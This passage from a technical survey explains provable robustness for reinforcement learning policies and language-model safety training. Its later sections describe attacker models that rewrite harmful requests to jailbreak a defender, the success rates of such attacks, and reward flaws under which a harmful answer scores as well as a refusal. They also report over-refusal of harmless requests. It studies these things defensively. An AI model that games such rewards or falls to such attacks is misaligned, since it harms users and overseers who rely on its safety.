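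| 1 | 1 | 0.5 to 1.5 | 1.5 to 2.5 |
| 2 | 1.5 to 2.5 | 1 to 3 | 2.5 to 5.5 |

The expected return is 6 without an attack and stays between 4 and 8 under any permitted attack.

With a learned model, CAROL widens the range of states at every step by a margin for the model's error. The model may still exceed that margin with probability $\delta_E$ per step. If $\hat R$ is the average lower bound over $N$ simulated episodes of $T$ steps, Yang and colleagues prove that with probability at least $1-\delta$ the true worst-case return $R$ satisfies

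$$R \ge \hat R - \sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{Var}}{\delta N}} - \left(1-(1-\delta_E)^T\right) C$$

The second term is sampling error, which shrinks with more episodes. The last term covers the chance that the model is wrong at some step, and more episodes don't reduce it. Yang and colleagues set the margin so that the model stays within it 90% of the time, which makes the factor in front of $C$ 0.65 over ten steps. $C$ depends on the largest possible model error and on how strongly the policy and model amplify small differences. If they double a difference at every step, $C$ is about 1,000 times as large for 20 steps as for ten.

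In the experiments, CAROL's certified returns were better than those of policies trained with other robust methods. But the certificates covered perturbations of only 1/255 per observed number, 13 to 19 times smaller than those used in training. The bounds were also informative only over short periods, becoming poor by 10 steps for Ant and 20 for HalfCheetah, out of 1,000 in a full episode. The published figures are values of $\hat R$, before subtracting the last two terms.

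The theorem also requires the 90% limit to hold for every state and action, but Yang and colleagues measured the model's error on a held-out part of the collected data. An attack could steer the robot into states that the data barely cover. As with the policy, a low average error doesn't rule out a large maximum error.

### Proofs without a time limit

A certificate function assigns a number to each state. If these numbers satisfy a few conditions, the system behaves well forever, so we can prove this without following the system step by step.

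A Lyapunov function proves that a system settles at a target state. *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems* (Abate, 2025) compares it to stored energy. The function must have its minimum only at the target and decrease along every path near the target. For the system that halves $x$ at each step, $V(x) = x^2$ works because each step reduces it to a quarter. This argument covers every future step, while the loose interval calculation failed almost immediately.

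A barrier function proves that a system never enters an unsafe state. Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu (2025), in *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically*, give three conditions for a function $B$:

1. $B$ is zero or positive in every initial state.
2. $B$ is negative in every unsafe state.
3. Wherever $B$ is zero or positive, its rate of change is at least $-\alpha(B)$, where $\alpha$ is an increasing function with $\alpha(0) = 0$.

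The third condition lets $B$ fall while it is large but not when it reaches zero, so it can't become negative.

For the car, let $d$ be the distance to the wall and $v$ the speed. The stopping distance is $v^2/10$, so a natural choice is $B = d - v^2/10$. Under full braking, $d$ and the stopping distance shrink at the same rate, so $B$ stays constant. A car 50 metres away at 20 metres per second has $B = 10$ and can stop in time. At the same speed but 30 metres away, it has $B = -10$ and cannot. This is the state from which the earlier policy crashed.

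Random disturbances call for a supermartingale, a quantity whose expected next value is never higher than its present value. Kong, Escobar and colleagues (2026), in *Training with Hard Constraints*, use one to prove that a system will probably reach a goal before it enters an unsafe region. Their function $V$ must meet four conditions:

- It is never negative.
- It is at most 1 in every initial state.
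- It is at least $\beta$ in every unsafe state.
- Its expected value falls in every state outside the goal and the unsafe region.

The probability of success is then at least $1 - 1/\beta$, because $V$ starts at 1 or less and can't rise on average. If the system reached the unsafe region with probability $p$, the average of $V$ would be at least $p\beta$, so $p$ can be at most $1/\beta$. With $\beta = 20$, the system succeeds at least 95% of the time.

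### Finding a certificate

Engineers traditionally designed these functions by hand. A newer approach trains a second network to serve as the certificate, often together with the policy. A learner proposes the function and a verifier checks it:

1. The learner trains the certificate network on a sample of states until the conditions hold there.
2. The verifier searches the whole state space for a state where a condition fails.
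3. If it finds one, the learner adds that counterexample to its sample and trains again.
4. If the verifier proves that there is none, the certificate is valid. The loop may also run out of time first.

Suppose the learner has sampled only speeds up to 10 metres per second and proposes $B = d - 2v$ for the braking car. Under full braking, this function changes at a rate of $10 - v$, which is never negative at the sampled speeds. The verifier then tries higher speeds and returns the state $d = 30$, $v = 15$, where $B$ is zero but falling by 5 per second, which violates the third condition. After more training, the learner might arrive at $B = d - v^2/10$, which passes verification.

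The car needs only 22.5 metres to stop from 15 metres per second, so it was never in danger in that state. The counterexample showed a flaw in the certificate rather than in the policy. A failed proof is therefore weak evidence that a policy is unsafe. Failing to find an attack is similarly weak evidence that the policy is safe.

The learner's errors don't invalidate the result, because a wrong certificate fails the check. The result does depend on the verifier being correct and having the right model. Abate describes a verifier that relies on the system's full equations, even though the learner uses only samples.

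### How quickly the cost grows

Checking the conditions everywhere takes a lot of computation. Henzinger and colleagues consider a simple method that tests a grid of points and covers the gaps between them using a limit on how fast the functions can change. If the grid needs 100 points along each axis, a system with five variables requires 10<sup>10</sup> points and one with ten requires 10<sup>20</sup>.

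Kong and colleagues build the check into training. They divide the state space into cells and use bound propagation to calculate the worst violation of each condition in every cell. They train the certificate network to reduce these violations, and if the total reaches zero, the certificate is proved. The program splits the cells with the largest violations and merges neighbouring cells that pass easily.

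The table shows average results for a random system with a fixed controller, where each proof guaranteed a 95% chance of success:

| State variables | Cells | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 607 | 14 seconds |
| 3 | 7,319 | 11 minutes |
| 4 | 61,228 | 71 minutes |
| 5 | 342,208 | 32 hours |

An earlier method ran out of memory at three variables. Going from four variables to five multiplied the running time by 27, and another increase of that size would mean about five weeks for six variables. Kong and colleagues also certified a ten-variable system in about a minute and a half, but only with a statistical method that allows violations in a small part of the state space.

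Their most realistic full proof concerns the XV-15, an experimental NASA aircraft with tilting rotors. Training a controller and a certificate together for its transition from near-hover to forward flight took 23 hours. The model had three state variables. The proof guarantees a 95% success rate, and the controller always succeeded in simulation.

These proofs assume that the equations for the dynamics and the noise are exactly right. If the real aircraft responds differently from the model, the certificate may not apply to it. The convergence theorems for poker abstractions had the same limitation, because they were correct for a simplified game rather than the one people play.

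The choice made by a policy with memory depends on past observations as well as the current one, so a proof must cover every memory state that a real history could produce. Marzari and colleagues list memory, transformers and strategic opponents among the open challenges. KataGo uses a large network and faces strategic opponents, so proving that no further cyclic attack exists is far beyond these methods.

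### Value functions as certificates

Reinforcement learning may already produce something close to a certificate. Many of its algorithms estimate a value function, the expected future reward from each state. *Value Functions as Supermartingale Certificates* (Abate, Contro and colleagues, 2026) proves that if a policy meets its specification with probability one, then its value function under a suitable reward can be turned into a supermartingale. This holds even when the state space is continuous.

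In the simplest case, the agent must keep returning to a target forever, and it receives a reward of 1 at each step it spends there. If $V(s)$ is the value of state $s$, the certificate is

$$W(s) = \frac{1}{1-\gamma} - V(s)$$

Suppose an agent walks down a corridor and stays at the target once it arrives. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the target has a value of 10, and the states one, two and three steps away have values of 9, 8.1 and 7.29. $W$ is therefore 0 at the target and 1, 1.9 and 2.71 in the other three states, so it falls with each step toward the target. The theorem also requires a limit on the expected time to reach the target and a set of states that the agent never leaves. A second version of the theorem covers more general specifications, including reaching a goal while avoiding hazards, but it discounts rewards in a less common way.

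Abate and colleagues ran the tests in a maze of 20 by 20 cells where the agent sometimes slips sideways. For each of eight specifications, they compared a policy that always met it with one that sometimes failed, calculating the value functions exactly. All the certificates for the reliable policies passed the check, and all those for the unreliable ones failed. One of the unreliable policies succeeded 83% of the time, but the theorem can certify only policies that succeed with probability one.

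Abate and colleagues leave value functions estimated by neural networks for future work. Small errors in those estimates could make the check fail. In the corridor, fifty steps from the target, $W$ falls by only 0.0057 per step on a scale that runs to 10, so it can appear to rise if the estimates for two neighbouring states are each wrong by 0.003 in opposite directions. An inaccurate value function can still be a valid certificate if it passes the check, because the conditions don't depend on where the function came from. But the check requires the expected value of $W$ at the next step, and therefore the transition probabilities.

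### Blocking unsafe actions at run time

A shield checks each action the policy proposes and replaces any that would leave the provably safe region. The guarantee does not depend on the network's own choices, so it holds even for an untrained policy. But if the shield constantly replaces its actions, the policy may be useless at its task.

The car's barrier function can serve as a shield. At 50 metres and 20 metres per second, the shield lets the policy coast for half a second, which brings the car to 40 metres and $B$ to zero. The shield then blocks further coasting and applies the brakes. Marzari and colleagues report that researchers have demonstrated shields mainly on small problems with discrete states.

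Henzinger and colleagues propose a monitor that calculates, at regular intervals, where the system could go in the near future and verifies the certificate only there, instead of checking the whole state space in advance. If the check fails, the monitor issues a warning and can hand control to a backup. For the warning to come in time, each check must finish before the next observation and look ahead by the time needed to react plus two observation intervals. For a car that needs four seconds to stop and observes its state every 0.1 seconds, the monitor would have to verify 4.2 seconds of possible motion in less than 0.1 seconds. Henzinger and colleagues tested the monitor on a simulated satellite rendezvous. The monitor needs reliable limits on how the system can move, but not access to the policy, and the backup has to work from wherever it takes over.

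A shield also depends on the accuracy of its model. On a wet road where the brakes slow the car at only 4 metres per second squared, a car that starts braking at 40 metres hits the wall at about 9 metres per second, even though the shield worked as designed. The designer could base the barrier on the weakest braking expected and use $B = d - v^2/8$. The car would then start braking at 50 metres, and the proof would cover every road on which the brakes achieve at least 4 metres per second squared.

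## What can sampling and added noise certify?

Sampling only requires running the policy, so it works even when a network is too large for layer-by-layer bounds or the environment's equations are unknown. A run of successful episodes gives an upper bound on the policy's failure rate, but only under the test conditions. If the policy adds random noise to its observations, sampling can also give a lower bound on its return against any attacker who can change those observations by only a limited amount.

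### What a clean record proves

If a policy fails in a fraction $p$ of episodes, the chance of no failure in $n$ independent episodes is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this chance to 5% gives the upper limit on the failure rate at 95% confidence:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{\ln 20}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

After 10,000 episodes without a failure, we can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 0.03%. Hoeffding's inequality gives a looser bound of 1.2% for the same test because it allows for much more variable results.

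Showing that a policy fails less than once in a million episodes takes 3 million episodes without a failure, or 5.7 years of testing at one minute per episode. A single failure raises the requirement to about 4.7 million episodes. A policy has to be much safer than the target to pass reliably, because even one that fails once in 10 million episodes has a 26% chance of failing at least once in 3 million.

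The sample count restarts from zero whenever the network changes. Suppose a team tests 20 networks that all fail at exactly the rate the test is meant to rule out. Each has a 5% chance of passing, so the chance that at least one passes is 64%.

The bound also no longer applies when conditions change. Suppose a driving policy always crashes in a certain kind of fog, but the fog occurs in only one test episode in 10 million, so the policy would probably pass the test. If the fog occurs on one in 1,000 trips in deployment, fog alone causes crashes on 0.1% of trips. If deployment makes no kind of episode more than $k$ times as likely as in the test, the failure rate can rise at most $k$-fold, but an adversary who chooses the conditions need not stay within that limit. For example, the cyclic attack on KataGo relied on positions that seldom arise in self-play.

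### Searching for rare failures

Directed search looks for conditions likely to cause a failure instead of waiting for them to come up in random tests. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato et al., 2018) proposed learning where to look from weaker versions of the agent. Weaker agents fail more often, so they provide enough examples to train a network that predicts failures. In simulated driving and humanoid control, this method found failures orders of magnitude faster than random testing.

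Such a search can also estimate how often failures occur, if the tester weights each failure to correct for how the search chose it. Suppose one starting condition in 100,000 makes a policy fail 10% of the time, so the policy fails once in a million episodes overall. If the tester uses this condition in half of 1,000 episodes, about 50 of them fail. The condition is about 50,000 times as common in the test as in reality, so each failure gets a weight of 1/50,000, or 0.00002. The estimated failure rate is 50 × 0.00002 / 1,000, or one in a million.

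A search that finds many failures quickly can still overlook others, and the estimate can then be badly wrong. Suppose the search has missed another condition that occurs once in 10,000 episodes and in which the policy always fails. The 500 ordinary episodes have a 95% chance of missing it too. If they do, the estimate is about 100 times too low.

Some methods for mapping whole regions of unsafe inputs are faster than PREMAP but give only probabilistic guarantees. Marzari and colleagues report that, in tests on the aircraft collision-avoidance network, ε-ProVe and RF-ProVe mapped nearly as much of the unsafe region as PREMAP in less than a tenth of the time, with errors of 0.02% and 0.06%. These maps cover single decisions, and Marzari and colleagues list rare failures over long episodes as an open problem.

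### How noise gives a guarantee

Randomised smoothing began as a way to certify image classifiers. Kumar, Levine and Feizi (2021), in *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning*, extended it to whole episodes. At every step, the agent adds normally distributed noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to each number it observes and acts on the result. The tester runs this noisy policy without an attacker and measures how often it reaches a target return. If the probability is at least $p$, then against any attacker with a total budget of $B$ it is still at least

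$$\Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \frac{B}{\sigma}\right)$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $x$. With $p = 0.95$ and $B = \sigma$, the result is 0.74. For an attack fixed in advance, the argument has four steps:

1. Treat all the noise in an episode as one long list of numbers. The attack moves the centre of its distribution by a distance of at most $B$.
2. The lists that lead to success have a total probability of 0.95. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard result in statistics, the set that loses the most probability when the centre moves contains every list whose noise in the direction of the attack is below $1.645\sigma$.
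3. An attack of size $\sigma$ uses up one standard deviation of that margin and leaves $0.645\sigma$.
4. A normal variable stays below 0.645 standard deviations with probability 0.74.

A real attacker can adapt, because the agent's actions reveal information about the noise it has already drawn. Kumar and colleagues prove that adapting doesn't weaken the bound. In the worst case, an adaptive attacker does no more damage than one who uses the whole budget on the first number of the first observation. They also construct a one-step game in which the probability falls exactly to the bound, so the bound can't be improved without further assumptions about the policy or the environment.

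The guaranteed probability falls quickly as the budget grows:

| Success without attack | $B = 0.5\sigma$ | $B = \sigma$ | $B = 2\sigma$ | $B = 3\sigma$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.87 | 0.74 | 0.36 | 0.09 |
| 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.91 | 0.63 | 0.25 |
| 0.999 | 0.995 | 0.98 | 0.86 | 0.54 |

The success rate in the formula must be a lower confidence limit, not the measured average. If 9,500 of 10,000 episodes succeed, the limit at 95% confidence is about 0.946, and the guarantee for $B = \sigma$ drops from 0.74 to 0.73. Even if all 10,000 episodes succeed, the limit is only about 0.9997, which guarantees success in half of all episodes up to a budget of $3.4\sigma$. A million successes in a million episodes would raise that budget only to $4.5\sigma$.

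To bound an expected return, the tester applies the formula to every possible target. Suppose the noisy policy always earns 0, 100 or 200 points, and it earns at least 100 with probability 0.99 and 200 with probability 0.95. Its mean is 100 × 0.99 + 100 × 0.95 = 194. An attack of size $\sigma$ can lower the two probabilities to as little as 0.91 and 0.74, so the guaranteed mean is about 165.

### How the budget adds up

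The budget $B$ covers the whole episode. It is the Euclidean norm of all the changes, which is the square root of the sum of their squares. An attacker who changes each observation by 0.1 over 100 steps uses

$$B = \sqrt{100 \times 0.1^2} = 1$$

With $\sigma = 1$, the guarantee in this case is 0.74. Over 1,000 steps, the same attack uses 3.16, and the guarantee falls to 0.06.

The attacks on simulated robots were far larger by this measure. Changing each of the 111 numbers in Ant's observations by 0.15 amounts to 1.58 per step, or about 50 over 1,000 steps. A guarantee of 0.74 against such attacks would require noise with a standard deviation of 50, more than 300 times the 0.15 change to each number.

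Longer episodes weaken the certificate even when early mistakes hardly matter later, because the formula has to allow for environments where a single early perturbation ruins all later rewards. Kumar and colleagues obtained useful bounds for a version of Pong that ends after one point, but not for a full game to 21. In Pong, an attacker has to attack each point separately, and attacking 25 points takes five times the budget of attacking one. The noise the agent can tolerate doesn't grow to match. If the budget $B$ rises from $\sigma$ to $5\sigma$, the guarantee falls from 0.74 to 0.0004.

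### CROP and ReCePS

*CROP* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2021) limits how much the attacker can change the observation at each step, and first certifies single decisions. The policy averages the network's estimated value of each action over many copies of the observation, with added noise of standard deviation $\sigma$, and picks the action with the highest average. If the averages, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, are 0.8 for the best action and 0.3 for the next, no change to the observation smaller than $0.68\sigma$ can alter the choice. If they are 0.52 and 0.50, the guarantee only covers changes smaller than $0.025\sigma$.

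CROP also provides three bounds on the return of a whole episode, including an expectation bound and a percentile bound. The expectation bound subtracts the largest loss that the noise would allow for any policy. In the example with a 95% success rate and a total attack of $\sigma$, it guarantees only 0.15, compared with 0.74 from the formula above. The percentile bound is much tighter: under the same attack, the median return can't fall below the 16th percentile of the noisy policy's returns when there is no attacker. Mu, Marcolino and colleagues (2023) point out in *ReCePS* that CROP doesn't cover attackers who adapt.

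CROP computes the last bound by search. It uses the certified decisions to work out which actions an attacker could cause at each step, follows every resulting episode and takes the lowest return as the bound. This requires a deterministic environment, and the number of episodes can grow exponentially with their length. If an attacker can switch between two actions at each of 20 steps, there are about a million episodes to follow.

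ReCePS treats an attack as a change in the probabilities of different episodes. It uses convex optimisation to find the lowest expected return among all distributions of episodes within a stated distance of the unattacked one. In the main tests, Mu and colleagues used 1,000 episodes to set up the bound and 10,000 more to calculate it at 99% confidence. The method also covers limits on the sum of absolute changes to the observations, or on the number of actions an attacker can replace. When the limit is on replaced actions, the policy randomises its actions instead of its observations.

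| Certificate | What it bounds | Attacker's limit | Main condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy smoothing (Kumar and colleagues) | Chance of reaching a return, or expected return | Total Euclidean size over the episode | Attacker can alter each observation only once, when it arrives |
| CROP, single decisions (Wu and colleagues) | Whether the action stays the same | Euclidean size at one step | Finite set of actions |
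| CROP, percentile | A percentile of the return | Euclidean size at each step | Attacker doesn't adapt to the noise |
| CROP, search | Lowest possible return | Euclidean size at each step | Deterministic environment |
| ReCePS (Mu and colleagues) | Expected return | Total Euclidean or absolute size, or number of changed actions | Known limit on how far an attack can shift the distribution |

Mu and colleagues report that ReCePS gives higher bounds than policy smoothing for larger budgets, especially in the video game Freeway, although the advantage shrank as they added more noise. With unlimited episodes, the advantage would have to disappear. In a one-step game where the return depends only on the first noisy number and falls as that number rises, an attack lowers the chance of reaching every target by the full amount that Kumar and colleagues' formula allows. The returns alone can't rule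 out such a game, so no valid bound based only on them can be higher than the formula's. Any real improvement must come from how ReCePS handles sampling error.

### How close do attacks come to the bounds?

No attack can push the true return below a valid certificate, so if an attack lowers the return to the certified value, that value is the exact worst case. Wu and colleagues found no gap between their search bound and the results of attacks over a wide range of attack sizes. In Pong, however, the search gave a bound above zero only for small attacks. Some training methods did equally well under attack but had very different certificates.

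In CartPole and one-point Pong, the return that policy smoothing certified was higher than the return an undefended agent earned under attack. The smoothed agents did much better under attack than their certificates guaranteed. Kumar and colleagues could not tell whether the certificates were loose or the attacks were weak.

Weak attacks are a real possibility. Sun, Gao and Weng (2024), in *Breaking the Barrier*, developed an attack that adds noise while it searches for a perturbation, so that the perturbation works on the noisy observations the agent will use. They tested it on an agent that takes a majority vote over noisy copies of each observation. The table shows average scores when the attacker could change each input by at most 0.05:

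| Game | No attack | Standard gradient attack | Attack that allows for the noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 20.4 | 19.4 | 18.4 |
| Freeway | 34.0 | 32.0 | 6.6 |
| RoadRunner | 47,480 | 17,740 | 0 |

In Freeway, the agent would have seemed almost immune based on the standard attack. A certificate doesn't depend on how good the attacks are, but it covers only attacks within its budget.

### The cost of the noise

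The guarantee applies to the noisy policy. If an operator turns the noise off to improve performance, the guarantee no longer holds, even though the network is the same.

The noise is also much larger than the attack it guards against. A CartPole episode has up to 200 steps with four numbers each, or 800 numbers. An attack of total size $\sigma$, spread evenly over all 800, changes each number by about $0.035\sigma$. The noise typically changes each one by about $\sigma$, or 28 times as much.

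Sun and colleagues found that earlier smoothed agents received substantially less reward than ordinary agents when not attacked and were hardly more robust when attacked. They largely fixed this for Pong by training a second network to remove the noise before the policy acts, and their agent scored 20.4 out of a possible 21 without an attack. Under the strongest attack, their agents received 2.16 times as much reward as earlier smoothed agents, averaged over their methods.

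Wang, Moore and colleagues (2025), in *CAMP in the Odyssey*, instead train the policy to have a better certificate. They observe that certified returns are usually far below ordinary returns and quickly drop to zero as the budget grows. Certificates come from sampling and a numerical search, so gradient training can't improve them directly. CAMP therefore rewards the network for decisions that small changes to the observation would not alter. To keep training stable, the main network also imitates the choices of a separate reference network that learns the task in the usual way. Wang and colleagues report certified returns up to twice those of earlier methods.

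### Certificates for risk-averse objectives

A bound on the expected return can hide rare bad episodes, as a limit on expected cost can. Li, Panda and Xiang (2026), in *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations*, extend ReCePS to exponential utility, which gives bad episodes more weight:

$$U_\beta = \frac{1}{\beta}\ln \mathbb{E}\left[e^{\beta G}\right], \qquad \beta < 0$$

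For small $\beta$, this utility is roughly the mean return plus $\beta/2$ times the variance. If a policy earns 1 or 0 with equal probability, its mean return is 0.5, but its utility at $\beta = -0.6$ is 0.43. Unlike CVaR, this measure uses every episode.

Li and colleagues trained policies with different values of $\beta$ and certified each one at several levels of risk aversion, including none. In a lunar landing simulation, risk-averse training generally gave higher certified bounds than ordinary training, even for the plain expected return. The bounds rose as the training value of $\beta$ went from −0.3 to −0.7, then fell at −0.8. They followed a similar pattern on CartPole and a machine repair problem. The paper plots these bounds as curves and doesn't report the spread across training runs, so the exact turning point is uncertain.

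The machine repair problem suggests an explanation. An early repair costs 2, and a breakdown costs 5. The best policy repairs the machine once its wear passes a threshold, and risk-averse training lowers that threshold. Suppose the true wear is 8 and an attacker makes it look like 6. A policy with a threshold of 7 wrongly waits, while one with a threshold of 4 still repairs the machine. But a policy with a threshold of 1 repairs almost constantly, and the cost of those repairs lowers its certified return even though its decisions are hard for an attacker to change.

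The advantage of risk-averse training was clearest at large attack budgets, where the certificates are least informative. In the lunar lander task, the noise had a standard deviation of 0.05, and the budgets ranged up to 1, or 20 standard deviations. At that size, a valid bound can hardly exceed the lowest return the noisy policy could earn, with or without an attacker. Higher bounds at such budgets mostly reflect better worst episodes, and a finite sample may not include the worst possible one.

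## Do the guarantees carry over to language models?

Language models have weaker guarantees than game-playing policies. Constrained training aims to limit the average harm score that a learned judge gives a model's responses over a fixed distribution of prompts. Training against an attacker model would, in theory, guarantee a safe response to every prompt, but only at an exact equilibrium. In practice, both approaches reduce harmful responses, but attackers not seen in training still succeed, in some tests most of the time.

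A language model is a policy that observes a prompt and, in the simplest version, acts by writing a complete response. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of responses, a second network called the reward model learns to predict their choices, and training then raises the reward model's scores for the language model's responses. Each episode usually lasts one step, so the factors of $1/(1-\gamma)$ that made other bounds loose don't arise. The weak points in the guarantees are the reward model and the choice of prompts.

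### A limit on learned cost

*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan et al., 2023) applied constrained training to language models. Crowdworkers ranked responses separately for helpfulness and harm, and labelled each one safe or unsafe after checking it against 14 categories of harm. The researchers trained a reward model on the helpfulness rankings and a cost model $C_\psi(x,y)$ on the harm rankings and safety labels. The cost model is trained to give the response $y$ to prompt $x$ a positive score if it is unsafe and a negative score if it is safe.

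The original goal was to keep the cost of every response at or below zero. Since reinforcement learning can't easily enforce such a limit, Dai and colleagues replaced it with a limit on the average and trained with the Lagrangian method:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D},\,y\sim\pi}\left[C_\psi(x,y)\right] + d \le 0$$

Here $\mathcal{D}$ is the distribution of training prompts, and a larger $d$ makes the limit stricter. The formula limits the cost model's mean score on prompts drawn from $\mathcal{D}$. A model can meet this limit even if a minority of its responses score very badly, just as the 90/10 policy met its budget despite its worst episodes. A user who keeps sending prompts that cause those responses gets harmful output far more often than other users.

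The cost model also makes mistakes. A version trained on data from all three rounds of the project correctly classified 85.8% of test responses as safe or unsafe. The crowdworkers agreed with one another about safety only 66.5% of the time. Training pushes the language model towards responses with low cost scores, so it can favour harmful responses that the cost model wrongly rates as safe.

Training still reduced harmful responses. Before the second and third rounds, researchers added prompts that had exposed weaknesses in the model. On a separate set of evaluation prompts, crowdworkers judged 2.45% of the final model's responses harmful, down from 53.08% for the original model.

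### A high-confidence test

Safe RLHF doesn't check that the finished model meets its limit. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, added such a test. Their method, HC-RLHF, trains with a stricter limit and then measures the model's cost on $m$ prompts held back from training. It calculates an upper limit on the mean cost from the measured mean $\bar C$ and standard deviation $s$:

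$$\bar C + t_{1-\delta,\,m-1}\,\frac{s}{\sqrt{m}}$$

where $t$ comes from Student's t-distribution. If this number exceeds the threshold, the algorithm returns "No Solution Found" instead of a model. With 4,000 prompts, a standard deviation of 10 and $\delta = 0.1$, the margin is about 0.2. A measured mean of −0.3 would then pass a threshold of zero, while −0.1 would not.

The probability that HC-RLHF returns a model that breaks the limit is provably at most $\delta$, however poorly the Lagrangian training worked. The proof assumes that the sample mean follows a normal distribution, which is reasonable for large samples unless a few rare responses have enormous costs. It also assumes that deployment prompts come from the same distribution as the test prompts. Chittepu and colleagues acknowledge that users may break this assumption by rephrasing requests to avoid detection.

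In 30 trials with $\delta = 0.1$, the method never returned an unsafe model. If the trials were independent, this would put the failure rate below 9.5% with 95% confidence, just under the guaranteed limit of 10%. But the trials resampled the same data, so the evidence is somewhat weaker.

The threshold is less meaningful than in Safe RLHF, because HC-RLHF trains its cost model only on comparisons. Adding 5 to every cost would leave the comparisons unchanged, so they can't determine which score separates safe responses from harmful ones. Safe RLHF uses crowdworkers' safety labels to set that point at zero. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) also trains its cost model on absolute safety labels, and it replaces the changing Lagrange multiplier with a fixed penalty. Even with labels, the limit applies to the cost model's scores rather than to harm itself.

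### A limit on the tail

Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, address rare, very harmful responses. Their method, RAD, compares the new policy's costs with those of a reference policy, usually the model before reinforcement learning. It sorts both sets of costs and compares them quantile by quantile. Training requires the improvements, averaged with chosen weights, to reach at least $\kappa$. If only the worst tenth of responses has any weight, then

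$$\mathrm{CVaR}(C_{\text{new}}) \le \mathrm{CVaR}(C_{\text{ref}}) - \kappa + \ell$$

where $\ell$ is the weighted average of the increases in cost at quantiles where the new policy is worse. The full reduction of $\kappa$ therefore requires $\ell$ to be zero, which the constraint doesn't enforce.

Suppose the reference policy's costs in the worst tenth are 50 in the lower half and 60 in the upper half, while the new policy's are 20 and 100. The improvement of 30 in the lower half averages 15 over the whole tail, which satisfies a requirement of $\kappa = 10$, even though the CVaR has risen from 55 to 60. Chittepu and colleagues state that $\ell$ typically approaches zero as training converges. Even then, the guarantee is only relative to the reference policy, and in their experiments the cost model rated just 55% of that policy's responses as safe.

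The CVaR version of RAD raised this share to 97%, compared with 93% for Safe RLHF. It had a lower tail cost than Safe RLHF but a higher mean cost. On harmful prompts not used in training, a separate language model rated RAD's responses better in 28.6% of comparisons, Safe RLHF's better in 24.9%, and the rest as ties. That difference is within the spread between training runs.

### The attacker-defender game

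All these limits depend on where the prompts come from. In self-play, an attacker chooses them. In *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) trained a single model, Self-RedTeam, to play both attacker and defender. The attacker rewrites a harmful or harmless request, the defender responds, and a judge model scores the result. The attacker is also rewarded if the defender refuses a harmless request, so the defender can't win by refusing everything.

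Liu and colleagues prove that, at a Nash equilibrium, the defender responds safely to every prompt. The argument gives unsafe responses a reward of −1 and safe ones a reward of at least 0:

1. Suppose the equilibrium defender gives an unsafe response to some prompt.
2. The attacker could send that prompt every time, so the defender's equilibrium reward must be −1.
3. A defender that refused everything would earn at least 0.
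4. The defender could therefore gain by switching, which contradicts the definition of an equilibrium.

The proof assumes an attacker who can send any prompt and a reward that is negative for every unsafe response. The training reward may not meet the second condition, because it is the sum of a score for avoiding harm and a score for correctly refusing or complying. If the two have equal weight, a harmful answer to a prompt that the judge mistakes for harmless earns −1 + 1 = 0. A refusal also earns 0, so the reward doesn't favor refusing. Liu and colleagues add that their theorem describes an equilibrium and doesn't guarantee that training will reach one.

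The proof also treats the defender's response to each prompt as fixed, whereas language models usually choose words at random. Wen, He and colleagues (2026) point out in *MAGIC* that the guarantee then holds only in expectation. For example, suppose the hardest prompt allows a reward of at most 0, and the attacker always sends it. On another prompt, the defender could give a helpful answer half the time, earning 1, and a harmful answer the other half, earning −1. Its average reward there is 0, so the attacker gains nothing by switching to that prompt, and the defender can keep giving harmful answers to it without losing reward.

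Wen and colleagues therefore use a stricter solution, a subgame perfect equilibrium, in which the defender must respond as well as possible to every prompt, including those the attacker never sends. Every response the defender might give is then safe, if a safe refusal is always available. They say that computing this equilibrium exactly is generally intractable for language models, and they approximate it by training the attacker and defender in turn.

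The defender's strategy in this solution doesn't depend on the attacker. The defender sees the prompt before it acts, so its best response is the same no matter who sent the prompt or why. The attacker still matters because training can't cover every prompt, and the attacker's choices determine which ones the defender trains on.

An approximate solution would still give a bound if its exploitability were known. If safe responses earn exactly 0 and the exploitability is 0.05, the defender gives an unsafe response to any prompt at most 5% of the time. But someone who sent the worst prompt 100 times might have a 99.4% chance of getting at least one unsafe response.

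### Attackers absent from training

During training, Liu and colleagues' defender eventually gave harmless responses to its own attacker nearly 100% of the time. Other automated attackers succeeded much more often. The table gives the lowest and highest success rates among the attackers in each test. All the tests used versions of Qwen2.5-7B, but the studies used different judges and attack settings, so the rows aren't directly comparable.

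| Study | Attackers | Success against original model | Success after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Three | 30.5–88.0% | 18.5–80.0% |
| Wen and colleagues | Five | 43.9–75.0% | 11.3–54.7% |
| Wen and colleagues | One, over several turns | 94.9% | 85.4% |
| Paulus and colleagues | Three | 45.0–61.6% | 7.2–25.3% |

The last row comes from *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025), by Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues from Meta's AI research group. Its method, AdvGame, trains separate attacker and defender models.

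Training against an adapting attacker seems to help. In Liu and colleagues' tests on a larger model, attacks from one benchmark succeeded 37.2% of the time after self-play and 50.5% of the time after training on a fixed set of attacks. But training against an adapting attacker can also make a model less useful. AdvGame cut a Llama model's compliance with harmless but suspicious-looking requests from 98.8% to 69.9%.

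Wen and colleagues also tested attackers and defenders from different stages of training against each other. The attackers gradually stopped finding better attacks, which the paper describes as reaching an equilibrium. But outside attackers still succeeded, which shows that better attacks existed and that this was not the equilibrium in the theorem.

*CHASE* (2026) reports a similar levelling off. Over three rounds of training, the mean harm score under five attacks not used in training fell from 0.272 to 0.162 and then to 0.115. The paper describes the shrinking improvements as a sign that the game is converging. But if the improvements kept shrinking by the same factor, the score would settle near 0.08 rather than zero.

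### Why co-training stalls

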